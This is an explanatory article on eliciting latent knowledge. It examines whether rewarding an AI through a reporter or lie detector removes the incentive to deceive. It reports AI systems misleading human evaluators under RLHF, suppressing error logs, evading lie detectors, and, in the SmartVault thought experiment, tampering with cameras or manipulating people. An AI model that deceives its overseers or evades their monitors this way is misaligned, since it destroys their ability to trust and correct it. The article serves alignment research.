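# Does rewarding an AI through a reporter of its internal knowledge remove the incentive to deceive, or move it?

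## Policies, predictors and reporters

Developers train most chat assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the system's outputs and say which they prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the system to produce more of what they preferred. A well-known weakness of RLHF is that people can only rate what they see, so a system that makes a bad result look good can earn the same rating as one that achieved a good result, and sometimes a better one.

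One proposed remedy assumes that a capable model often represents the real situation internally, even when its human raters cannot observe it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem of getting a model to report such facts honestly. Developers could then reward a system according to the answers of a reporter, a component that reads out these facts, and rely less on human impressions. This might remove the incentive to deceive, or it might only change the target of the deception.

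### A cleaning robot and a photograph

Suppose a household robot tidies the living room while its owner is at work, then sends a photograph, which the owner uses to rate the room. The robot's *policy* is the part that chooses what to do, such as whether to vacuum the floor or sweep the crumbs under the rug. Training favours choices that bring high ratings. In a chat assistant, the policy is the language model, and its choices are the words of its answers.

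A *predictor* is a model that forecasts what people will observe. Here it takes a plan and predicts the five o'clock photograph. It can hardly predict a clean floor for the plan "sweep everything under the rug" without representing, in some form, that the crumbs have gone under the rug. The owner cannot see this in the photograph, so it is *latent knowledge*.

A *reporter* reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about what that state represents, such as "Are there crumbs under the rug?" Christiano and colleagues picture it as a second output branch of the predictor, which shares the computation that works out what is going on but produces answers instead of predicted video. Their questions concern plain facts about the world, so nobody has to settle what the AI is "trying" to do.

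In a neural network, the internal state consists of *activations*, the long lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes an input. A *probe* is about the simplest reporter there is: a small classifier that detects one property from those numbers. A typical probe computes

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the probe's estimate that the property is present. To build one for the robot, a developer would record the predictor's activations for many rooms with crumbs under the rug and many without, then fit w and b to tell the two groups apart. The probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) are of this kind. They take their input from a language model's residual stream, the running list of numbers that each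 layer reads and adds to, and one of them learns from simple true and false statements. A *lie detector* is a classifier, often a probe, that flags deceptive answers. It covers a single yes-or-no question, whereas the reporter that Christiano and colleagues want would answer any clear question a person might ask.

### What ratings of appearances reward

The robot's reward so far is

observation reward = H(o)

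where o is what the human observes, here the photograph, and H(o) is the human's rating of it. The actual state of the room affects the reward only through o. Say that vacuuming is slow, so that at five o'clock the photograph shows a half-finished floor and the owner gives it a 7. Sweeping the crumbs under the rug takes two minutes and earns a 9. Training on these ratings pushes the policy towards the rug.

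Here, a reward creates an incentive to deceive if deceptive behaviour raises that reward, whether or not the system intends anything.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises the argument. In its model, the policy has access to the full sequence of states s, while the human sees only observations o and forms a belief B(s | o), which assigns a probability to each state sequence that could lie behind them. The human compares outcomes by the return (total reward) they expect under this belief. Standard RLHF, which assumes the human saw everything, maximises the average believed return, J_obs, instead of the average true return, J.

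Believed and true returns can differ in either direction. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy, compared with a reference policy, makes the human overestimate its results by more on average and also scores higher on J_obs. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up real value to correct an unfairly low impression, like a student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done. Their theorem covers cases where each state always produces the same observation. If one policy is best by J_obs but not by J, and another is best by J but not by J_obs, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. The theorem therefore does not prove that partial observation always leads to deception, since some of the damage can come from putting too much effort into keeping the human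 informed.

Their smallest example involves a software agent that installs a graphics driver and then a second package, while the human sees only a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same with or without the command. If it fails, the log shows an error without the command and nothing with it, so the human cannot tell a hidden failure from no attempt. The agent therefore does better by suppressing errors unless the human is suspicious enough of a missing entry. In simulated training, the agent switched between hiding errors and logging them honestly at the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

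Experiments with real people support the same conclusion. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using automatic rewards that imitated human ratings. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. After training, approval rose by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward, and by 14.3 on the programs, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 points on the questions and 18 on the programs. The time limits restrict how far this result generalizes, since an unhurried expert would have caught more errors.

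The pressure does not always favour deception. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), models with this kind of training deceived much less than their base versions in cooperative conversations about nutrition and charity, but often deceived more in housing and bargaining tasks, where deception could help them reach the goal. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace the direction of the pressure to the reward. They took questions in which a user voices a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring of several new replies, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

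The finding that most favours a reporter comes from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which studied a shopping assistant that had private information about products while the customer saw only the price. Before it was trained for customer satisfaction, the assistant claimed that a product had a desired feature in 11.8% of the cases where its information showed otherwise; after training, it did so in 67.9%. Where it had no information on the feature, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Liang and colleagues conclude that training reduced the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than it confused the model about the truth. If so, a reporter could still find the truth inside the model. This support is indirect, because they estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, not from its activations.

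### Two rewards that look inside

A reward computed from a reporter's answers has the form

reporter reward = S(ρ(q₁, z), …, ρ(qₙ, z))

Here z is the internal state that the reporter reads from the model as the model processes the policy's plan or answer. The developers choose the questions q₁ to qₙ, ρ(q, z) is the reporter's answer to question q given the state z, and S is a rule that turns the answers into a number. For the robot, S might award ten points if, according to the reporter's answers, there are no crumbs anywhere in the room. The formula no longer includes H or o, so the robot earns nothing just for producing a spotless photograph or fooling the owner.

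This version removes the human judge from the original idea, in which Christiano and colleagues have a person look at the predicted video alongside the reporter's answers. It still depends on which kind of reporter training produced. A *direct translator* gives answers that follow from the predictor's state, while a *human simulator* gives the answers a person would reach from the video. If the reward is computed from a human simulator, it again depends on what a person would conclude from the video.

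A more cautious design keeps human approval and subtracts something when a detector fires:

penalty reward = H(o) − λ · D(z)

D(z) equals 1 if the detector flags the answer and 0 if it does not, and λ is the size of the penalty. The old incentive remains, with a penalty added for getting caught. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a reward of this kind in the labelling step of their experiment: 2 for a lie that the detector misses, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a lie that it catches. In the formula, H is 2 for a lie and 1 for the truth, and λ is 3. A false alarm does not lower the reward for a truthful answer, because a careful labeller reviews whatever the detector flags. They acknowledge that this reward does not remove the incentive to lie, since the best-scoring policy still deceives wherever the detector fails.

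How well the penalty deters lying depends on the detector's *true positive rate*, t, which is the share of deceptive answers that it flags. With these numbers, a policy whose lies are typical of the ones used to measure t earns 2 − 3t per lie on average, which is less than the 1 point for honesty once t exceeds one third. But training can change which lies a policy tells. A policy that learns to tell lies the detector misses earns 2 for each one, however high t was when the developers measured it.

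The *false positive rate* is the share of honest answers that the detector flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold on the detector's score catches more lies but also flags more honest answers. Developers usually choose the threshold based on how many false alarms they can tolerate. *Did you lie?* (2026), for instance, sets the threshold for several detectors so that 1% of ordinary replies would trigger them.

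A true positive rate also depends on which lies are in the test set. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) almost perfectly separated lies told under explicit instruction from truthful answers, but it barely distinguished spontaneous lies, which arose without one. Only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test answers for the smaller of two models were spontaneous, and 122 of 2,928 for the larger. A detector that caught every instructed lie and no spontaneous one would therefore still have a true positive rate of 91% on the smaller model and 96% on the larger. Wen and colleagues found a similar gap with a probing method, which worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code but did no better than chance on the misleading answers that ordinary RLHF had produced.

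### Removal and relocation

A reward *removes* the incentive to deceive if no deceptive behaviour scores above the best honest one. In symbols, with R for the reward,

max R(deceptive behaviours) ≤ max R(honest behaviours).

The incentive is *relocated* if some deceptive behaviour still comes out ahead, by way of the reporter or around it.

The most obvious way for the policy to deceive is to exploit the reporter's errors. If the robot's crumb probe was trained only on examples involving a rug, it may miss crumbs in a vase, and the policy then gains by hiding them there. The predictor's state still contains the information that the crumbs are in the vase.

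Training can also make deception harder to detect by changing the network's representations. This matters most when the reporter reads the same network that is being trained, because training can then alter the activations so that the same lie no longer produces the pattern the probe detects. Developers can prevent this by attaching the reporter to a *frozen copy*, a model whose weights stay fixed while the policy trains. The policy may still learn to write answers that the frozen copy misreads, but this again depends on the reporter's errors.

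Even a perfectly accurate reporter does not protect things nobody asks about. If it reports only on crumbs, it does not stop the robot from throwing away a letter to clear the table. Christiano and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own proposal, which covers only questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers. They imagine a ten-second advertisement so well chosen that, five years later, the viewer decides to devote their time to making paperclips. The viewer would never notice anything wrong, so no ordinary question would reveal the problem. They tentatively suggest a remedy that is separate from the reporter, which is to compare many possible futures that look equally good to the person today and distrust the rare one in which the person ends up with strange conclusions.

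Whether the incentive to deceive has been removed or moved depends on which behaviour would score highest under the reward, and training may never find that behaviour. A policy can stay honest under a reward that favours lying simply because it never tried the lie that would have scored higher. The incentive then remains, and a longer training run or a more capable policy could find that lie.

### How hard training pushes

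A reporter's score, used as a reward, is a stand-in for the true objective, and *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the law with exams. Marks normally track knowledge, but students with enough at stake may cheat, which raises their marks without increasing their knowledge. In reinforcement learning, they expect that optimising a stand-in reward first improves the true objective and then, past some point, makes it worse. They found such a drop in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small artificial environments with randomly drawn rewards. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a language model would go wrong, but it shows that the decline is common, though not inevitable.

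Whether a policy finds the reporter's weak spots depends partly on where its training examples come from. In *on-policy* training, the model generates answers and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reporter misses a lie, the lie is rewarded immediately and the model will produce more like it. *Off-policy* training uses outputs fixed in advance, such as stored pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The model can still learn from those pairs that lies tend to be preferred, but it can't try out lies of its own.

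Developers can also hold the policy close to a model they trust. With a *KL penalty*, training maximises

J = R − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R is the reward, π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes each answer than the reference model does. It is zero when the two behave identically and grows as they part. In the ideal case the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ · e^(R/β). Take a reference model that tells one lie for every thousand truthful answers, and suppose a lie earns 1 point more than the truth. With β = 1 the optimum is nearly three lies per thousand truths. With β = 0.2 it is about one lie for every seven.

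Shapira and colleagues use the same framework to derive the smallest penalty, λ, that stops training from making agreement with false beliefs more common than it was in the reference model. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) Applied to the lies in the example above, their formula gives λ = 1, exactly the extra point a lie receives, and the rate of lying returns to one in a thousand. That calculation assumes a detector that never errs. They warn that any practical detector is noisy, and that a policy trained against it may learn to exploit its systematic mistakes.

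## The SmartVault: choosing plans by a reporter's answers

Christiano and colleagues introduced the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) with a thought experiment in which a computer searches through possible plans and carries out the one that scores best. There is no trained policy, so the pressure on the reporter depends mainly on how many plans the computer tries, which makes it easy to measure.

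### A vault, a camera and a search

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. Its sensors and actuators (locks, motors, traps) can work together in ways its owner could not plan by hand, so an AI system operates them. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, meaning a sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People score some of these forecast videos, a second model learns to imitate their scores, and the system searches for the plan whose video the second model scores highest. Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing a brute-force search that tries one plan after another, although a realistic system would use learned shortcuts.

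People judge a plan only by its result and don't have to understand how it works, so the vault can use defences that no human would have invented. But they judge the result from a video, and a plan can make the diamond look safe by putting a fake on the pedestal or feeding the camera a recording. If tricks like these are more reliable than stopping the thief, the search will select a plan that uses them.

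Extra cameras would make this harder, and Christiano and colleagues favour them, but they don't want to depend on sensors alone. A sophisticated enough plan might defeat every sensor, and the owner would be in an arms race with their own security system if they had to keep adding cameras to guard against it. Sending a person to look may not help either, because in the worst case the researchers consider, the vault incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

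The owner can instead use a reporter to choose plans. A predictor that correctly forecasts normal-looking footage from a hijacked camera presumably represents the hijacking, just as the cleaning robot's predictor represents the crumbs under the rug. So for every plan, the owner asks the reporter, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and rejects the plan if the answer is no, without needing to find out how the trick works. Christiano and colleagues claim that this would permit "the same powerful optimization without incentivizing our AI to undermine our sensors".

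The claim is attractive because it puts no limit on the search. If the reporter answers correctly for every plan within reach, a plan that fakes the video does no better than one that lets the camera record the theft, so searching longer only finds better ways to keep the diamond. The approach depends on whether developers can train such a reporter.

### Two ways to answer the same question

To show how training could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with a *Bayes net*, a diagram of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows. Each node has a rule that gives its probabilities based on the values of the nodes pointing to it. In a simple net for the vault, an arrow might run from "a thief gets in" to "the diamond is in the room", and another from that node to "the video shows a diamond". Someone who sees the video can work backwards to the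 probability that a thief got in.

The predictor's net is enormous. One node holds the action sequence, two hold the earlier and later parts of the video, and the rest represent anything from the voltage on a wire to the location of the diamond. To forecast, the predictor fixes the actions and the earlier video, works out the probabilities of everything else, and outputs the later video. The human's net is smaller and has different nodes. A human labeling training examples sees the actions and both parts of the video, infers the rest, and uses the relevant nodes to answer the question.

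A direct translator computes each node in the human's net from the predictor's nodes. Suppose the human's net has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator searches these points for the diamond and picks the matching human value. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, names this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

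A human simulator takes only the actions and the two parts of the video from the predictor's net, then runs the human's inference on them.

Developers can't train the reporter on the hard cases, because people would label them wrongly. They can instead let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens and any tampering is clumsy enough to spot. They train the reporter on these easy cases and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. The table shows how the two reporters answer when asked whether the diamond is still there.

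| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief tapes a photo over the lens | A photo with visible tape | No | No | Yes |
| The vault swaps in a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes | No |

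The two reporters agree on every training example, so they have the same *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces, and the data favours neither. A labelling mistake favours the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake, while the direct translator's correct answer is counted as an error. Christiano and colleagues think developers could probably make such mistakes rare enough, but they are more worried that training could produce a human simulator even from perfect labels.

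If it does, the perfect fake gets a "yes", and the search ranks it as highly as it would without a reporter, because the reporter's answer only repeats the original evaluation.

### Trying to train the right one

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a remedy as a game. A "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a world in which that method would produce a bad reporter. The breaker's world only has to be possible, which is a deliberately harsh standard.

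One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other humans, and label the examples according to what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred software flaws to exploit. The operator exploits flaw 9, and an observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gives wrong answers in training. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred flaws still fits the data perfectly, even though it would miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

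Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. This might favour a translator, which only needs to locate the human's concepts in the predictor's net, over a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But that model stays the same size as predictors grow, while the translator may need to become more complicated. If a predictor represents the world as atoms or physical fields, "the diamond is in the room" may become a very long formula, and at some point the human simulator is the simpler reporter.

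Penalising slow reporters can favour plans that tamper with the camera early. Suppose the reporter reads the predictor's computation from the beginning and is penalised for each step it reads. A plan rigs the camera to show a diamond whatever happens, before the theft takes place. At that point, the predictor has not yet computed whether the theft will succeed, but its state already determines that the human will never notice. A reporter that stops as soon as it can tell either that the diamond is safe or that the human will think so will therefore stop early and answer "yes". In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues add that the vault itself might rig the camera in this way because no other kind of tampering gets a "yes" from this reporter. The search can select such plans without analysing the reporter, because it discards the plans that the reporter catches and keeps those that exploit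 its shortcut.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the original work, invited the public to improve on it. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and paid out $274,000 in total, including smaller awards for honourable mentions. Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, so that small changes in the world produce only small changes in its answers. For example, a robber might slide a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it. The first attempt takes a second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, and no viewer could notice it. A direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. A human simulator answers that the diamond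 is gone for the first nine attempts, then that it is still there on the tenth. A penalty on sudden jumps in the answers should therefore favour the translator.

To apply the penalty, developers need a measure of how much the world has changed, and the natural one is how much the predictor's internal state has changed. This measure can fail if the predictor stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters the list but reverses a sentence's meaning, so an honest translator's answers have to change abruptly. A human simulator's answers might then change more smoothly. Requiring the predictor to use a smoother representation doesn't clearly solve this, because the world itself can change abruptly. A slightly different push on a ball can leave it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center had found no definition of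 continuity under which the translator was reliably smoother than the human simulator.

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) observed that many of these counterexamples will strike readers as speculative or nitpicky. They show that a method could fail but give little indication of how often it would. Christiano and colleagues allow that the simple approach of training on easy questions might work in practice, but they wanted a method that works however the predictor thinks. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that one exists. By April 2022, Xu put the chance of a full solution at about one in three, in remarks that Astral Codex Ten reprinted. He said that the easy tricks seemed mostly ruled out but that nothing like a fundamental obstruction had turned up. A formal impossibility result for training honest answers by feedback followed in 2026.

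### A search against an imperfect reporter

Suppose developers get a reporter that behaves like a direct translator nearly all the time. An example with invented numbers shows how the remaining errors affect a search for plans.

The best guarding plan keeps the diamond with probability 0.90, and the camera shows a diamond whenever it is there. Every tampering plan loses the diamond, but the camera still shows one with probability 0.99. The system discards any plan the reporter flags, then chooses the remaining plan most likely to show a diamond on camera. The reporter never flags the guarding plan, but it wrongly clears 1 in 10,000 tampering plans, and its errors are independent.

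With no reporter, the system always tampers, because 0.99 beats 0.90. With a perfect reporter it always guards. With this one, the chance that a search over N tampering plans turns up at least one that the reporter has cleared is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N

The system then chooses that plan and loses the diamond. Otherwise it guards, and keeps the diamond nine times in ten.

| Tampering plans searched | Chance of finding a cleared one | Chance that the diamond is safe |
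|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 33% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.004% |

The reporter is equally accurate in all three rows, and would catch 99.99% of randomly chosen tampering plans in a test set. In a search over 1,000 plans, it raises the chance that the diamond stays safe from zero to 81%. In a search over 100,000, it is nearly worthless, because the search then selects plans on which the reporter fails. To keep the chance that the reporter clears any tampering plan below 1% at that size, its error rate would have to be about 1 in 10 million.

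A wrongly cleared tampering plan does harm only if it outscores the guarding plan. Under the rule above, it does so whenever the vault can control the camera more reliably than it can stop the thief. If the guarding plan worked with probability 0.995, no tampering plan would ever win, however many the reporter cleared. The result would also change if the system ignored the video and ranked plans by the reporter's estimate of the probability that the diamond is there. The guarding plan would score 0.90, so a tampering plan that the reporter wrongly scored at 0.60 would lose to it and do no harm. Only errors above 0.90 would matter. If a tenth of the wrongly cleared plans scored that high, a search over 100,000 plans would find one 63% of the time instead of nearly always.

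Real errors would not be independent, which can help or hurt. If the 100,000 plans were minor variations on ten basic tricks, and the reporter judged all variations on a trick alike, the search would have only ten independent chances and would succeed about 0.1% of the time. But a search that learns from near misses can find a weak spot far sooner than blind trial would.

The obvious defence is to use several reporters. Christiano and colleagues recommend training a varied set and treating a plan as suspect if any one of them reports tampering. If two reporters like the one above made independent errors, both would clear only 1 tampering plan in 100 million, and a search over 100,000 plans would find such a plan about 0.1% of the time. The chance would be much higher if the two had learned from the same people and shared their blind spots. Christiano and colleagues also warn that the method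 stops making sense if developers train the reporters to raise alarms, or simply to differ, because a lone alarm then no longer means much. Selecting reporters that agree with each other, as some contestants proposed, could do worse. The Alignment Research Center objected that if training tends to produce human simulators, the reporters that agree will be human simulators.

The same selection effect undermines checks that don't involve a reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers detecting hidden tampering by its resemblance to visible tampering. A vault that can make the camera show a diamond could, with a slightly different action, make it show something absurd, so a person could examine small variations on a plan and look for absurd results. But suppose the vault first installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its next 50,000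 actions match a code computed in advance. Any variation on those actions then cuts the power and prevents the tampering, so the check finds nothing suspicious. If such plans are possible, rejecting plans with recognisable tampering may leave only tampering of this kind.

It also discusses experiments to detect sensor tampering. An AI designing such an experiment could manufacture alarming evidence even in an honest vault, so alarming evidence alone proves little. A test could instead measure how quickly the evidence appears, assuming that exposing real tampering takes less work than faking it. In the example given, tampering for 200 steps takes 10 steps to expose, but tampering for 1,100 steps takes 100. With enough tampering, exposing the truth takes longer than faking evidence in an honest vault, so the most thoroughly corrupted vaults look the safest and a search for vaults that pass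 the test would favour them.

A milder search would do less damage. Suppose 1 plan in 100 is a guarding plan as good as the one above, the rest are tampering plans, and the system takes the first plan that passes the reporter and scores at least 0.90. It then tampers only about 1% of the time, however many plans there are. But the owner can no longer optimise as hard as before, which was the appeal of the original claim.

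Christiano and colleagues deliberately exclude this subject from work on ELK, listing milder forms of optimisation, "Goodharting" and the incentives of powerful optimisers among the problems they set aside. They expect some of these to come back in the course of the work, and think they will be easier to tackle in a concrete setting. They were also aiming for a reporter that never gives an answer when the model unambiguously "knows" a better one. By that standard, a reporter that clears 1 tampering plan in 10,000 has already failed. The calculation therefore doesn't refute their claim about a solved ELK, though it shows how little protection a nearly solved one might give against a strong search.

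### What a perfect translator cannot report

The predictor may not represent everything that matters. Suppose a plan builds a second machine that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can tell that the camera footage will look normal throughout, but it can't predict what the machine will do with the diamond. If the machine steals the diamond, even a perfectly honest translator can't report the theft, because the predictor's state doesn't represent it.

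Something similar could happen with a predictor that saves computation. Once a plan has permanently cut the camera off from the room, the real diamond no longer affects the footage. The predictor could stop tracking it and use the same part of its state for the diamond in the fake video. The translator would then answer "yes" to "Is the diamond there?", because the only diamond variable left describes the fake one. Asking "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" should still expose the plan, because the predictor had to represent the switch to fake video in order to start tracking the fake diamond, but the owner has to think of asking. This assumes developers train the predictor only to predict. Training it jointly with the reporter may change what it represents.

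The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* raises a stranger possibility, in which the predictor forecasts smiling faces correctly but in some sense "doesn't know" whether the people are real or the sensors have been tampered with. The paper compares this to the Fermat test for prime numbers, which checks that aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number a. Every prime passes, but so do some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Someone who selects numbers that pass the test and also meet a further condition may end up with Carmichael numbers. Similarly, a search for achievable plans that lead to predicted smiles may end up with sensor tampering, and a reporter would have no latent knowledge to read. The Alignment Research Center itself calls this an extremely weird situation.

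Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, doubts that a good translator would stay good. He expects an AI's abilities to jump at some point, with new concepts appearing faster than a reporter trained on the old ones could follow. If the reporter's abilities jumped too, developers would need a way to keep the reporter itself honest. His argument depends on a contested forecast of how AI will develop. If he is right, a reporter in the vault that tested perfectly last year would offer no assurance about this year's predictor.

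### Narrow questions and subtle manipulation

Christiano and colleagues restrict elicitation to clear questions that people already understand, and call this *narrow* elicitation. They most want to learn why a scene looks normal. If a person on camera looks like the one who was there yesterday, the reporter should distinguish "it is the same person" from "someone has swapped in a double". It doesn't have to explain how anyone made the double. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* later developed a separate strategy from this focus on why a scene looks normal. Developers find the reason the diamond appears on camera in untampered examples, then test whether the same reason explains a new case.

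An example from Christiano and colleagues shows a limit of narrow elicitation. Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris", but a tiny machine in his brain produced the word. It would be plainly false that Bob answered from memory, so the reporter must not give that explanation. Alice then asks Bob for a random number from 1 to 10, and a tiny machine makes him say "7". People explain such choices as chance, and narrow elicitation accepts that explanation even though the machine chose the number. The reporter may therefore attribute an outcome to noise when people don't understand its cause, even if somebody chose that cause with great care.

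Such hidden influence could change what people value without leaving anything for them to notice, as with the paperclip advertisement. Christiano and colleagues call this *subtle manipulation*, and it is a problem for how they hope to use a reporter over long periods. A person today can't judge the distant future by asking whether people have eaten or whether anyone has hurt them, but they can use those questions to compare possible versions of themselves a day from now and choose the one whose judgement they would most trust. That version then chooses another, and so on, with the AI predicting each choice. The AI acts on what the last person in the chain would approve of.

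This gives the AI something new to exploit. It could earn approval by leaving the people at the end of the chain free, safe and well supplied, or by making them easy to please, which might take much less effort. Even then, a perfectly accurate reporter would report that they are alive, healthy and delighted.

The reply is to separate the person who evaluates a future from the people who live in it. Suppose, with invented scores, that plan A leaves people with ample resources and they rate their situation 7 out of 10, while plan B leaves them with very little but persuades them to rate any situation 10. If each group rates its own future, plan B wins. If someone from plan A's future evaluates both, using the reporter to find out what each is like, the enthusiasm of the people under plan B does not count, and their poverty might bring plan B's score down to 3. Christiano and colleagues describe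 this as a special case of "decoupled RL", an approach to reinforcement learning that Everitt proposed in 2018.

This removes the reward for pleasing the inhabitants, but it does not help the evaluator detect manipulation that leaves no visible loss, because the evaluator still relies on the same narrow questions. For such cases, Christiano and colleagues fall back on comparing many possible futures and distrusting the odd one out. They imagine a case where this fails because most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad in ways nobody could detect from outside. Ordinary air would then be the odd one out, and the comparison would lead the evaluator to treat madness as the normal result of careful thought. They respond by favouring conditions close to those in which humans have always lived.

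The evaluator must also be someone the plan has not already influenced, and an evaluator from one future may want different things from the people in another. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge serious complications like these, but think the basic idea can probably work.

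## A 2026 proof on training honest answers by feedback

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training a system by marking its answers may not produce one that reports what it believes, even if every mark is correct, because a system that predicts the marker's opinion can earn exactly the same marks. The result covers every method of this kind, whereas the counterexamples to ELK proposals each dealt with one training method.

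### The training problem as a diagram

The proof uses *causal influence diagrams*, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node. Christiano and colleagues used ordinary Bayes nets for the SmartVault. An agent controls the *decision* node, and the *utility* node holds its reward. The diagram gives probabilities for every node except the decision. The agent's policy, π(D | pa), supplies the probability of each decision D given what the agent observes, pa.

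Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that reports the weather. It receives some measurements and a question, such as "Is the sun shining?", and its decision is the answer it gives. The developers can see the measurements, the question and the answer, so these variables are *observable*. They cannot see whether the sun is shining, so sunshine is *latent*. If O is the set of observable variables, the developers can only use a reward of the form

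U = f(O)

The people giving feedback can reward the AI for repeating a thermometer reading correctly, but not for being right about the sunshine, because they would have to know about the sunshine themselves. At best, they can reward answers that match what they infer.

A *training strategy* is a reward of this form together with an algorithm. The developers can set up certain versions of the environment, perhaps with more cloud or a faulty sensor. Friedl and colleagues call these versions *distributions*. The algorithm records the agent's actions, the developers' observations and the resulting rewards in these distributions, and uses the records to train the agent. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions S if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them. To solve ELK, a strategy has to produce a capable agent that also answers honestly about latent variables.

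### Truthful answers and honest ones

An answer is *truthful* if it matches the world and *honest* if it matches the agent's own best guess. The definition of honesty therefore needs two diagrams: M*, which describes the real environment, and Mᴬ, which describes the environment as the agent believes it to be. When someone asks about a variable Y, the answer y is honest if

Pr(Y = y | pa) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | pa) for every other value ŷ,

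with the probabilities taken from Mᴬ.

A football referee can be honest without being truthful, either because he lacks information or because he has a bad model of the world. In the first case, he relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats a mistaken offside call. In the second, his linesmen are perfect, but he believes that someone has bribed them and overrules a correct call.

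For a capable enough agent with enough information, honest answers and truthful answers are the same. Friedl and colleagues build on an earlier theorem that an agent close to optimal across many versions of an environment must have an accurate model of it. Let δ be the agent's *regret*, the expected reward it gives up compared with the best policy. Its probabilities then differ from the true ones by at most cδ, for some constant c. If its observations settle the answer, the correct value has a true probability of 1, so the agent gives that value a probability of at least 1 − cδ. If cδ is below one half, the correct value is the agent's best guess, so its honest answer is also truthful. The requirement that observations settle the answer is strict, and linesmen who are right 99% of the time do not meet it.

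Rewarding truth can encourage honesty even without that condition. If a referee is paid for each call that an infallible video review confirms, he should give his best guess every time, even though some will be wrong.

Economists have long known how to get people to reveal private information. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them. That incentive is present whenever someone bids, because the auctioneer has to hand over the object. An AI in use, however, usually gets no reward for an individual answer, so developers need training to produce honesty that carries over to questions nobody will mark.

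### The theorem and its proof

Friedl and colleagues represent feedback by adding a node for an evaluator, E, which can be a person or any other mechanism that grades answers. The agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is called an *evaluation simulator*, or a human simulator if the evaluator is a person.

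Their example is a model that learns to say whether a program is correct, using labels from a human engineer. The training programs are simple enough for the engineer to judge. Later the model meets programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. The theorem has four premises:

- The reward depends on whether the answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions, S.
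- The evaluator does make mistakes on at least one distribution outside S.
- The training strategy is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable on S, meaning that, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them.

Under these premises, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

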